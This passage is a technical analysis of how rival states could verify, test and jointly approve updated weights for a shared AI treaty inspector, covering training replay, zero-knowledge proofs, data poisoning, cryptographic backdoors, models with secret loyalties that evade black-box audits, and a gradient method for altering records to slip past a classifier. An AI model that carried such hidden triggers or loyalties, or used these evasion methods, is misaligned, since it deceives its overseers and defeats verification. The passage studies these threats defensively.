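They propose that many volunteers each certify some of the steps, but they don't say how many volunteers that would take. The run divides into about 810 stretches of up to 100 steps, so 810 people with one stretch each could cover it. If each of them picked a stretch at random, about 37 per cent would remain unchecked:

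$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{810}\right)^{810} \approx 0.37$$

The stretches therefore need assigning, and preferably to more than one person each, since a dishonest volunteer could approve a bad step.

Rival states could each replay the whole run themselves, so they wouldn't need volunteers or have to trust anyone else's audit. The replay would take a single H100 about 880 days, but a government with 810 H100s could finish it in a little over a day by starting from all the saved states at once.

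Every replay of Open-1B depends on RepOps, a proprietary library. If RepOps contained hidden code that altered certain calculations, the trainer and all the auditors would get the same altered weights, just as two rebuilders using the same corrupted compiler get matching files. The two sides could instead agree on a written specification of the arithmetic and each write their own software for it. That would be a lot of work, but they would only have to do it once.

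### The cost in speed

Gensyn compared its method with a well-optimised version of the same training in PyTorch, a standard library. These are the speeds in tokens per second, excluding hashing time.

| Computers (8 GPUs each) | PyTorch | Open-1B's method | PyTorch's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 42,100 | 6.8 times |
| 2 | 534,000 | 82,700 | 6.5 times |
| 4 | 923,000 | 159,700 | 5.8 times |
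| 6 | 1,136,000 | 217,500 | 5.2 times |

Donaghy and colleagues put the slowdown at about five times, which seems a little low. The actual run also hashed every step, which cut its speed to 169,400 tokens per second, so PyTorch would have been 6.7 times as fast. The gap also narrows in the lower rows partly because the slow network between the computers held PyTorch back more. On a faster network, the slowdown might stay closer to seven times.

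The comparison is also uneven because Open-1B does most of its multiplication with 8-bit whole numbers, while the PyTorch version used 16-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, Gensyn's method was 12 times slower than PyTorch on one computer.

The penalty may fall, however. *CertiSum* (2026) describes exact training with 4-bit numbers. The product of two 4-bit numbers has few digits, so a 32-bit running total can often hold the sum of these products without rounding, and then the order of addition doesn't matter. CertiSum identifies when this is the case and otherwise uses slower exact arithmetic. It gave identical training states on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and was often faster than ordinary 16-bit training, partly because shorter numbers are quicker to multiply.

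Even a sevenfold slowdown may be tolerable for an inspector. A fine-tune might use a few hundred steps, and an extra hour or two of computing is a small burden if it produces a file that both sides can reproduce.

### Checking only some of the steps

ReplayAudit, by Xia and colleagues, lets a client who pays a company to fine-tune a model check a random sample of the training steps without repeating the whole job. The company hashes a record of every step and periodically saves the complete training state. The auditor draws the sample only after the company has sealed these records, because a company that knew the sample in advance could do just those steps honestly. For each sampled step, the auditor loads the nearest earlier saved state and replays the training from there.

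If $k$ of $N$ steps are bad and the auditor checks $s$ steps at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad step is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible samples that miss every bad step. With 10 of 200 steps checked, the results are:

| Bad steps | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 41% |

A modest sample is a reasonable deterrent to a company that skips work to save money, because it has to skip many steps. A hostile maintainer needs only one bad step to swap in other weights, so the auditor must check 180 of the 200 steps to have a 90 per cent chance of sampling it. The real odds are somewhat better because the auditor also replays the steps between the saved state and each sampled step. But the maintainer can place the swap just before a saved state, where few other samples would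 reach it.

Xia and colleagues try to improve the odds by looking first at steps with unusual records, such as a sudden jump in the error. The trainer supplies these records, and the replay checks whether they are true. When five steps used a learning rate (the step size in training) four times too high, the auditor needed 19 samples for a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of them, against 74 with purely random sampling. When the trainer had skipped five updates, the records showed little sign of it, and two of three runs needed 92 samples. The researchers knew which steps were bad when they calculated these numbers, but a real auditor would not. A careful attacker could also keep the records looking smooth, so purely random sampling seems safer against a maintainer who may be hostile.

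In a full test, they fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps and planted three faults. The auditor drew ten steps to check, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, because the trainer had reported a change of zero and the replay gave about 0.085. Training took about six minutes and the audit, which stopped at this fault, took about two and a half. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults found both. The replays matched exactly in all 2,100 steps tested on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, but only when run on the same type of GPU with the same software. The settings that make this possible slowed the 7-billion-weight model's training by 13 to 50 per cent, depending on the length of the text samples, far less than Open-1B's slowdown.

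Replaying every training step is better than replaying a sample of them for inspector weights. A full replay of a 200-step fine-tune takes about as much compute as the fine-tune itself, and it leaves no unchecked step for a hostile maintainer to exploit.

### Proving the training without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof is cryptographic evidence that someone did a calculation correctly, and others can check it without seeing the inputs. This would suit a maintainer who has to keep the training examples secret. Making the proof takes a lot of computation, though checking it is quick.

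In 2024 Abbaszadeh and colleagues took 22 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 10 million weights, using a batch of 16 images. Srivastava and colleagues trained and audited a comparable step in six seconds. Later systems handle much larger models by proving only fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed.

| System | Task | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
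| Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024 | One full training step, 10 million weights | 22 minutes |
| VeriLoRA, 2026 | One fine-tuning step, 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, 2025 | One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds |

The VeriLoRA figure comes from *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). For comparison, replaying one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-weight model took Xia and colleagues about 3.6 seconds, though the batches differed. The last row is from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which reports a final proof of 4.1 megabytes that a laptop can check in about a fifth of a second. At 17 seconds each, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take almost two days.

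*zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. Its times for a complete proof are estimates, made by timing each operation separately on made-up data and adding the results.

Existing systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs performed, because they work with exact whole-number arithmetic and the model first has to be converted to a simplified form. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this is unacceptable for training, where the point is to show what the GPUs did. They propose proving the GPUs' own arithmetic, but only for randomly chosen parts of the run. The trainer would commit to the recipe beforehand and publish hashes of intermediate results during training. Devices on the network cables would independently record what the computers sent each other.

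They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the trainer's costs for a model the size of the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, not counting the cost of making the proofs. An earlier analysis by Baker and colleagues put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the cost of training. The new design is a plan with 13 open problems, and its designers think a working prototype is about three years away. For now, replay is the only one of these methods that rivals could apply to a whole fine-tune at reasonable cost, if they can share the data.

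### When the training data is secret

Anyone who replays a step needs the weights and the examples used in it. This is no obstacle for Open-1B, because everything is public. But an inspector's training data would include examples of violations, and anyone who saw them would learn which ways of cheating the inspector was trained on and could work out which were left out.

If the two sides build the inspector together, they have to share the data, so both can replay the training. If a neutral body maintains it, other auditors whom both sides trust could replay the training. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only with auditors to whom the trainer is willing to show the weights.

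The replay could also run inside a protected chip, which would attest to the program it ran and reveal only whether the hashes matched. The parties would then depend on the chip's manufacturer again. According to Srivastava and colleagues, users lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the attestation key from even one GPU.

### What a declared recipe can hide

A matching replay shows that the trainer followed the recipe, but the recipe itself may contain harmful examples, and checking for their effects requires testing the weights. Xia and colleagues explicitly say their audit is not meant to catch such data.

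Even with harmless data, the trainer could run the same recipe with a thousand different seeds and publish the version that happens to overlook a certain kind of violation. Every replay with that seed would match the published weights. Srivastava and colleagues found that changing the order of the data altered a model much more than differences between GPUs did, so a trainer can influence the model more by choosing the seed than by choosing the rounding.

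A simple remedy is for the parties to fix the data and settings, publish their hash, and only then draw the seed from a source that none of them controls. ReplayAudit's full design uses a public random-number service to choose which steps to check, and the same service could supply the seed. The trainer then gets one attempt. If it asks for another because the first run failed, the other side should be able to see the failed run.

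### Larger training runs

Nobody has yet shown an exact replay at the scale of the largest models. Judging by Gensyn's published speeds, training Open-1B took about $4.5 \times 10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Training the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$, more than 8,000 times as many, on 16,384 GPUs. Its weights alone take up about 810 gigabytes, so an auditor could not replay even one step on an ordinary computer.

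Newer training methods make replay even harder. Many recent models use only a small part of their weights for each token, and many go through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and learns from their scores. A replay of reinforcement learning has to reproduce those answers exactly, in addition to the updates. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues doesn't yet cover either method.

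### Trust inherited from the starting model

An inspector that has to read computer code or training records would need the abilities of a large language model, so its maintainer would almost certainly fine-tune an existing one. Replaying that training would confirm every fine-tuning step but would not check the starting weights. If the original model's developer had planted a backdoor in those weights, it could survive the fine-tune, and the replay would reproduce it exactly.

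The starting weights therefore play the same role as the bootstrap seed in a Linux distribution. Open-1B, like Guix, starts from almost nothing, since its initial weights are random numbers that anyone can calculate from the published seed, 42. Its whole history is open to inspection, but it isn't a capable model. It scored 25.9 per cent on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is about what guessing would give. Gensyn attributes its weaker results to the slow method and a limited budget, which restricted it to a tenth of the training data used for a comparable model, OLMo 2 1B. OLMo 2 1B itself scored only 26.9 per cent, so the small size of both models probably matters as well.

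Wheeler's test for a corrupted compiler has no obvious counterpart here, because two language models fine-tuned on the same examples from different starting points will have entirely different weights and will disagree on some cases even if neither is corrupted.

The problem is much smaller for a specialised inspector such as the Chinese warhead verifier, which the two sides can train from random weights. Both could replay its entire training history and would not have to trust an earlier model.

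For an inspector that reads text, the parties could at least choose the starting model carefully. Developers of open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek publish the weights but not always the data. Developers of models like OLMo and Apertus also publish the data and recipe, so both sides could search the data for anything suspicious. They still could not confirm that the developer used only that data, because those training runs aren't exactly repeatable. Choosing a model from a developer with no ties to either side would make a deliberate backdoor in the starting model less likely, but replaying the fine-tune would not rule one out.

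## Testing new weights for hidden behaviour

Replaying the training run also reproduces anything harmful in the data or the starting weights, so the other side has to look for harm in the training examples and in the finished network's behaviour.

### What a backdoored inspector would do

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax authority that buys a neural network to screen tax returns. The network is right about 90 per cent of returns drawn at random. But its maker has added a secret list of people whose returns always pass, and another of people whom the authority will probably audit. In another version, the network passes any return that contains a small secret change, such as "133 E 64th St." in place of "133 East 64th Street", and the company sells the secret to tax evaders.

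A backdoored inspector could report no breach whenever the maintainer's own side puts a mark in its records, perhaps an odd file name. It could also report false breaches by the other side, but only occasionally, so that they look like ordinary errors. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) notes that backdoored text classifiers can stay highly accurate on clean inputs while giving the attacker's chosen label to any input with the hidden trigger.

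False reports are easier to discover than missed breaches, because a falsely accused party will protest, while a party that got away with a breach has no reason to complain.

### How few examples it takes

Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding harmful examples to the training data. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

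The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

The same pattern appeared when researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still refused when given a phrase similar to the trigger, so a tester who came close to the trigger would have seen nothing unusual.

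These backdoors were simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the ones planted in the original training would survive later safety training. Another of their backdoors, which switched the model's language from English to German, slowly weakened with more training on clean text. Nobody knows whether 250 examples would teach an inspector to overlook a complicated breach. But a hostile maintainer writes the training set and could include thousands, so the low number matters more for outsiders, who may be able to slip in only a few.

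Outsiders can influence the starting model through the public web. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that in 2025 a security researcher placed text in public code repositories that the developer of DeepSeek R1 used for training, and that users could then bypass the model's safety rules. Filters give limited protection, because attackers can plant more documents. If a filter removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents, the attacker must plant 250,000 instead of 250. For an imagined model trained on 100 trillion tokens, Banerjee and Aarne calculate that the 250,000 documents would contain 287 million tokens, or 0.00029 per cent of the text. They assume 1,150 tokens per document. Souly's documents averaged 1,680, which gives 420 million, still a tiny share.

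### Reading the training data

Suppose a training set has 1,000,000 documents, 250 of them planted. Reviewers read a random share $s$ of the set and recognise a planted document with probability $r$ when they read one. The chance of catching at least one is roughly

$$P = 1 - (1 - s\,r)^{250}$$

| Share read | Documents read | Every planted one recognised | One in ten recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
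| 1% | 10,000 | 92% | 22% |
| 5% | 50,000 | Over 99.9% | 71% |
| 12% | 120,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

At five minutes each, 120,000 documents would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work. Two governments could afford that.

The figures in the last column are optimistic because they are calculated as if each document gave reviewers an independent chance of detection. One attacker probably wrote all 250, using the same trick. If "one in ten" means that reviewers have a one-in-ten chance of recognising that trick at all, their chance of detecting it is still only 10 per cent after reading the entire set.

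A planted example for an inspector would probably look less strange than gibberish, and could be an ordinary record of a breach labelled "no breach". Experts from both sides can check for this by labelling the records themselves, without seeing the maintainer's labels. A fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples would take about 830 hours, or a month's work for five people. If honest labellers disagree on 1 per cent of records, the experts would expect about 100 disputes, and 250 planted labels would raise that to about 350. A careful maintainer might plant fewer, but the parties can delete every disputed example and train again without proving intent.

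Correctly labelled training data can still pass on hidden behaviour. In a process called subliminal learning, a model with a hidden trait generates data unrelated to that trait, and a second model trained on this data picks the trait up. This works only if both models come from the same base model. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects it in the data. A sensible precaution is to have a model unrelated to the inspector write any artificial training examples.

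### Backdoors protected by cryptography

Some backdoors are provably impossible to find in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that outsources the training of a loan-approval network. The dishonest trainer keeps a secret key and uses it to make tiny changes to an application so that the network approves it.

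"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives its broadest result for any classifier, assuming only that digital signatures are secure. Someone who can feed inputs to the network and read its answers, but lacks the key, has no practical way to find even one input on which the backdoored version differs from the original. The xz backdoor was hard to find for a similar reason, because it did nothing unless the person connecting held a private key. But rivals who share an inspector would have the weights file, and the proof doesn't cover people who can look inside the network.

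A narrower result holds even when people have the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient program can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one. The proof applies to simple networks with one hidden layer, built on random features of the input.

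Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in one version of this construction, people without the key can manipulate the network more effectively than the key holder can. They extend the idea to networks with many layers, and their backdoor does give its owner an advantage that nobody else can match in practice. For any input, the owner can find a different input that gives almost the same output. An inspected party might use this to make a breach look like an innocent record, though the altered record would also have to be believable.

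Their proof requires whole-number inputs, a first layer of fixed random numbers that compresses them, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Language models don't fit because their developers train the first layer along with the rest. A 2024 extension covers some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as far from practical, and it requires even honest models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits. These theorems therefore neither show nor rule out that someone could hide an undetectable backdoor in an ordinary trained language model. A small network that reads whole-number detector counts, like the Chinese warhead verifier, could come closer to meeting their conditions.

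Some backdoors need dishonestly chosen random numbers. Drawing the numbers from a source that neither side controls, as with the training seed, also blocks these backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having several servers, at least one of them honest, generate the numbers together. This works for a network trained from scratch, but for a fine-tuned language model it covers only the fine-tuning, because the original developer alone chose the earlier random numbers.

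### Why poisoned labels are easier to uncover

A maintainer who cannot tamper with the random numbers or edit the weights by hand still controls the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that a backdoor planted only through the labels of training examples cannot be protected by a secret key, because any training that teaches the network to recognise a trigger is itself a method for learning that trigger. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and get a network that recognises the trigger. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker's training also fails.

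Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this. The attacker and the defender both became more successful as they used more examples when the trigger depended on a simple secret, but neither did better than chance when it depended on a secret of cryptographic strength.

The defender needs inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which are hard to get, and Kaneko leaves open how to find them if the attacker makes triggers rare. Parties that share an inspector's training data are better placed than most defenders because they already have the poisoned examples. They only have to work out which ones they are, and checking the labels independently would help. The argument doesn't cover a backdoor already in the starting weights, or training inputs specially designed around the secret.

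### What audits of finished models found

A maintainer could also train an inspector that appears to work normally but favours one side, without relying on a fixed mark. Researchers call this a secret loyalty.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built such models and then tried to detect them. They fine-tuned versions of the language model Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage extreme acts that would help one particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did so in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met those conditions, and in at most 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician.

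The researchers tried five ways of getting the models to reveal their loyalty, such as asking directly or writing the start of the answer for them. They collected 30 answers for each combination of method, model and level of prior knowledge. No answer revealed the loyalty unless the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew which kind of user triggered it. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best combination revealed the loyalty in five of 30 answers. When the researchers diluted the poisoned data with ordinary conversations, the best result fell to one in 30.

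Rivals would have an advantage over these auditors because they know whom a disloyal inspector would favour. They could run every test record twice, changing only the details that identify its owner, and compare the verdicts. Lamerton and Roger made a similar comparison by substituting four other politicians for the favoured one. When the auditor knew everything about the loyalty, 18 per cent of answers showed loyalty to the favoured politician, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for the others. The method works only if the tester changes whatever detail the model responds to, which could be a file format instead of a name.

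Audits also produced false alarms. The researchers gave Petri, an automated auditor, the politician's identity and the conditions, and had it run 20 conversations with each model. It drew out loyal-looking behaviour in 40 per cent of audits of the doctored 1.5-billion-weight model and 70 per cent of audits of the untouched version, so an auditor relying on these results would have picked the wrong model.

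Even a much better test would raise many false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose one update in 50 has a backdoor, and a test flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of clean ones. Out of 1,000 updates, it would flag 18 of the 20 bad ones and 49 of the 980 good ones, so about a quarter of the alarms would be genuine. Nobody knows what proportion of inspector updates have backdoors. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look at the data before any accusation.

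Checking the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate 100 random training conversations for how worrying they were. It picked out poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though with less precision. But these conversations encouraged political violence, which is much easier to notice than a wrong label. Sampling would also usually miss rarer poisoning. If only 250 of a million documents were poisoned, a sample of 100 would contain one of them about once in 40 attempts.

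Examining a model's internal workings is more promising than asking it questions. Lamerton and Roger cite an earlier blind audit in which direct questioning never succeeded under realistic conditions, while researchers who analysed the model's internal activity recovered some hidden objectives. Simple detectors trained on internal activity have also caught backdoors planted by researchers. It is unclear whether they would catch a backdoor whose maker had trained the model to evade them.

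IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI to detect backdoors in neural networks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how the programme moved from detection towards reducing the damage backdoors can do, and concludes that the problem is hard enough to need more research.

Another idea is to make the network justify each decision. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* studies language models that quote the evidence for a label, so that a defender who doesn't know the trigger can decide whether to accept the label or send it for review. With an inspector, this would work better for false accusations than for missed breaches. The accused party could safely read the quotation because it comes from its own records, but the other side cannot see why the inspector passed a record without seeing part of that record.

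### What a perfect test score shows

Suppose the parties test an inspector on 3,000 known breaches and it finds them all. If its true miss rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a perfect score 5 per cent of the time comes from solving

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$. With $n = 3{,}000$ the parties can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent. With only 30 tests, the same rule gives 10 per cent, so Lamerton and Roger's zeros leave room for a fair amount of undetected behaviour.

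This holds only if the tests are independent random draws from the same kind of material that the inspector will later examine. A cheating party chooses its material. If a fraction $q$ of real breaches carry a mark that the inspector always ignores, the miss rate is

$$(1-q)\,p + q$$

and a party that knows the mark can set $q$ to 1. It then gets away with every breach, while the inspector's 0.1 per cent remains true of unmarked ones.

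Adding random tests is very unlikely to reveal the mark that triggers hidden behaviour. A code of twelve letters and digits has $36^{12}$, or about $4.7 \times 10^{18}$, possible values. If each of a million test records contained a random code, the chance of including the right one would be about one in five trillion. Goldwasser and colleagues likewise warn that random spot-checks fail to catch wrong behaviour on rare inputs.

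Testing is still good at finding honest mistakes and clumsy backdoors. It is more useful if each side writes its own test breaches and keeps them secret, because a maintainer who knows the tests can train the network to pass them. The parties can also run the old and new versions on the same records, as Lily does with software, and examine any breach that only the old version reports.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

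Some methods make a network safe whether or not it has a backdoor. In their 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

Their simplest example is a program $P$ that adds numbers, with the result wrapping around at some limit as on a clock, and gives a wrong answer for 15 per cent of possible inputs. To add $x$ and $y$ safely, the user picks a random number $u$ and asks the program for $x+u$ and $y-u$, then asks it to add the two results. The random number cancels out:

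$$(x+u) + (y-u) = x + y$$

The program never receives the original pair, so an error on that pair doesn't matter. If the errors are scattered at random, all three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time ($0.85^3$). The user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which soon becomes almost certain to be correct.

This method depends on knowing how the right answer to one question relates to the right answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that versions of it work for problems in which the true answers closely follow a linear formula, a polynomial or certain simple yes-or-no rules, such as short decision trees. Nobody has a comparable rule for whether a set of training records reveals a forbidden training run. If the parties had one, they could probably write it as ordinary code and would not need the neural network.

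A cruder approach is to alter each record before the inspector sees it. Putting every address into one standard form would defeat the seller of spellings that evade tax, and an inspector's operators could similarly rename files and sort settings. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) analyses a related method, adding random noise to the input, and finds that the defender has to know roughly how much the trigger can change the input. An attacker who knows the method can choose a trigger that still works.

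The other side could also fine-tune the inspector a little more on its own clean examples. Souly and colleagues saw this kind of training slowly weaken a backdoor. But the signature-based backdoors in the 2022 paper can survive further training. Other researchers, cited by Lamerton and Roger, found that some kinds of safety training can hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

### Comparing separately trained inspectors

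Diverse double-compiling exposes a corrupted compiler by using a second, independently developed compiler. Rivals could do something similar with inspectors trained separately by different people. Banerjee and Aarne propose that governments buy AI systems from several developers and use them to check each other's work.

The comparison is weaker for neural networks, because even honest inspectors will disagree on some cases. If two inspectors each make independent errors on 2 per cent of records, they would disagree on about 392 out of 10,000, give or take about 20. A backdoor in one of them that affects five records would hardly change that total.

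Somebody could examine all 392 disagreements, but the records are confidential and the inspected party can't judge its own case. The parties could instead combine the verdicts automatically. The table shows the case where one inspector is corrupt and always gives the verdict its maker prefers on a targeted record, while the others have the same 2 per cent error rate.

| Rule for reporting a breach | Marked breach missed | Targeted innocent record reported |
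|---|---|---|
| One corrupt inspector decides | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two reports it | 2% | 100% |
| Both of two report it | 100% | 2% |
| At least two of three report it | 4% | 4% |

With two inspectors, the parties have to choose which kind of cheating to prevent. Three inspectors limit both kinds, so they are the better choice even though the parties must train and check an extra network. Only the combined verdict should leave the building, because three separate answers would reveal more than a single verdict.

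The 4 per cent figure holds only if honest errors are independent, and they probably won't be. Inspectors trained on similar examples will tend to miss the same unusual breaches, and a cheating party that knows this can use those breaches together with the mark. The parties can measure how often inspectors miss the same test breaches, but only for the kinds of breach they thought to include.

A shared starting model would be worse, because one backdoor in its weights could end up in all three inspectors. Choosing different developers reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because many of them train on the same public web pages and could take in the same planted documents. Training three small networks from random weights, each on data its maker collected separately, would come closest to independence. For an inspector that has to read text, the parties would have to settle for starting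 models from developers with different data and no common owner.

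## Approving and installing new inspector weights among rival parties

Suppose three blocs of states, A, B and C, have agreed not to train AI models above a certain size. The same inspector model examines training records in all three and reports only "breach" or "no breach". Version 4 is in use when bloc A discovers that a company could evade it by splitting one large training run into pieces that look like separate small ones, so the inspector needs new weights.

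There is no public record of rival governments updating a shared AI inspector. Most of the steps in such an update have a counterpart in ordinary software, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concluded that many of the technologies for checking compliance with international AI agreements had yet to be built or stress-tested.

| Step | Already in use | Still only a proposal |
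|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Signed lists of hashes for AI models | A recipe that rivals fix together before training |
| Checks | Exact replay of a small model's training | A closed room where rivals test weights together |
| Approval | Updates that need several signatures | A separate threshold for each bloc |
| Log entry | Public logs with witnesses | Inspectors that refuse unlogged weights |
| Trial | Old and new software running side by side | A joint comparison on confidential records |
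| Installation | Signature checks and version counters | Checks that hold up in the inspected party's own building |
| Expiry | Expiry dates on signed lists | Extensions that a set share of the blocs can grant |

### Proposing version 5

The parties first have to settle who may propose an update. If only the maintainer can, the checkers have fewer versions to examine, but a bloc that the inspector keeps falsely accusing has no way to get a correction considered. If every bloc can, one of them could submit so many versions that the others' experts have no time to check each one properly. Letting each bloc propose a limited number of updates a year would largely solve both problems.

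A proposal also needs a reason that others can test, for example that version 4 misses 60 simulated split runs, version 5 catches them, and verdicts on all other test records stay the same. "Improves accuracy" is too vague to test. If version 5 changes verdicts on unrelated records, the stated reason doesn't explain the update, and the maintainer should have to account for the difference. Jia Tan gave a plausible reason for replacing two test files in xz, but the new files contained a corrected version of the backdoor.

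### Fixing the files by hash

The maintainer commits to the recipe before training, so it can't train many versions and pick a convenient one, and commits to the weights afterwards. The commitment has to cover everything that can change a verdict, including the program that runs the weights, the question put to the model and the alarm threshold. An inspector typically calculates a score between 0 and 1 and reports a breach if the score is above the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 could make the inspector far more lenient without changing its weights.

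In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation published a specification for signing whole models. The signing tool hashes every file in a model and signs a list of the hashes. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change. NVIDIA signs models in its public catalogue this way. The signer can use an ordinary key, a certificate or one of Sigstore's short-lived certificates. Such a signature proves no more than one on a software update does, and users decide whose signature they require. Rivals could use the same kind of list and add their own approval rule.

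A plain hash doesn't always keep a small file secret. If the alarm threshold has only 100 possible settings, anyone can hash all 100 and see which one matches. The maintainer can prevent this by adding a long random number $r$ to the file $m$ before hashing:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

The maintainer publishes $c$ and gives $r$ and $m$ only to the checkers, who can confirm that $r$ and $m$ produce $c$. Nobody else can test guesses at $m$ without $r$, and the maintainer can't swap the file later without changing $c$. If two blocs have different values of $c$ for version 5, or the maintainer can't produce a file that matches, the process should stop.

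### What each bloc checks

The blocs could divide the checks or each do all of them. Dividing them takes less work, but a bloc that relies on a rival's result has no evidence of its own. Replaying a short fine-tune takes little compute, so each bloc should do that itself and test the weights with its own secret examples of breaches. Reading the training data takes much longer, so the blocs could reasonably split it, provided at least two of them read each example.

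The blocs should also seal their findings and open them together, because otherwise the last bloc to report could copy the others. If a replay takes a day and a bloc approves the update within an hour, that bloc evidently hasn't done the replay.

### Published or sealed weights

These checks require access to the weights, and access also helps anyone who wants to cheat. With the weights, an inspected party can calculate how the inspector's score $s$ responds to each part of a record $x$, then change the record in the direction that lowers the score:

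$$x \leftarrow x - \eta \, \frac{\partial s}{\partial x}$$

This is the calculation used to train a network, except that it adjusts the input instead of the weights. The party can repeat it in private until the score falls below the alarm threshold. Text can't change by tiny amounts, so there the party would try substituting words. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a similar search, in which a developer keeps modifying forbidden work until a classifier accepts it. The altered record still has to be consistent with what the computers did, which makes cheating harder but not impossible.

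If the weights are sealed, the party has to experiment on the real inspector, and every failed attempt produces a breach report. Cankaya points out in a working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, that a party hoping to cheat in secret is caught if it fails to stay hidden even once.

However, sealed weights have a serious disadvantage because independent researchers can't check them for a backdoor or test whether the inspector treats one bloc's records more harshly. A national regulator that inspects companies can keep the weights to itself and examine them freely, since it has no reason to evade its own inspector. But each of the three blocs is both inspector and inspected, so any government allowed to audit the weights could also use their weaknesses to evade inspection.

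Petrie and Aarne think that it would be hard to keep a classifier's logic secret from a state, and that some agreements would depend on everyone being able to see how the mechanism works.

Both papers suggest making leaked weights less useful by keeping old records and examining them again with newer versions of the inspector. A company that finds out what version 4 misses would then also have to fool versions 5 and 6, whose weights don't exist yet. This deters cheating only if a breach discovered two years later still has consequences.

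### A hash-only log, a closed room or an attested chip

The simplest arrangement is to keep the weights sealed and publish only their hash in a log. Everyone can then confirm that all the data centres use the same file without learning its contents. But nobody can tell from a hash whether the weights are any good.

Experts from all three blocs could instead examine the weights in a closed room. Cankaya has designed such a facility for checking records of AI work, and it could also be used to check an inspector. It contains at least three sets of computers that are not connected to any outside network. The inspected party trusts one set, the inspecting party another and a third party the last. Fibre-optic splitters copy every input to all three. Each set computes the result separately, and the result leaves the room only if all three agree. The two sides need to jointly inspect only the simple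 optical parts, which contain no electronics that could hide anything.

For version 5, each bloc's computers would confirm the hash of the weights, replay the training and run the tests. The blocs would release a short agreed statement from the room, for example that the replay matched and the inspector found 2,990 of 3,000 test breaches. Afterwards they would destroy the storage.

Information can still get out. A computer rigged to disagree blocks the result, which reveals one bit, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a maximum number of such faults. People are a bigger problem when the secret is a weakness in the weights, because an expert who notices that the inspector ignores records in a certain format can remember that without copying anything. The blocs could allow only tests agreed in advance, but then nobody could follow up an odd result, which is often how people find hidden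 behaviour. Using fixed tests for most of the work and letting a few small mixed teams explore seems a tolerable compromise.

The closest precedents are the information barriers used in nuclear arms control. One of them, CIVET, ran jointly developed software on a simple computer that both sides could inspect fully, but it never had to run anything as complicated as a language model. Cankaya still lists getting data, code and instructions into the room safely as an open problem.

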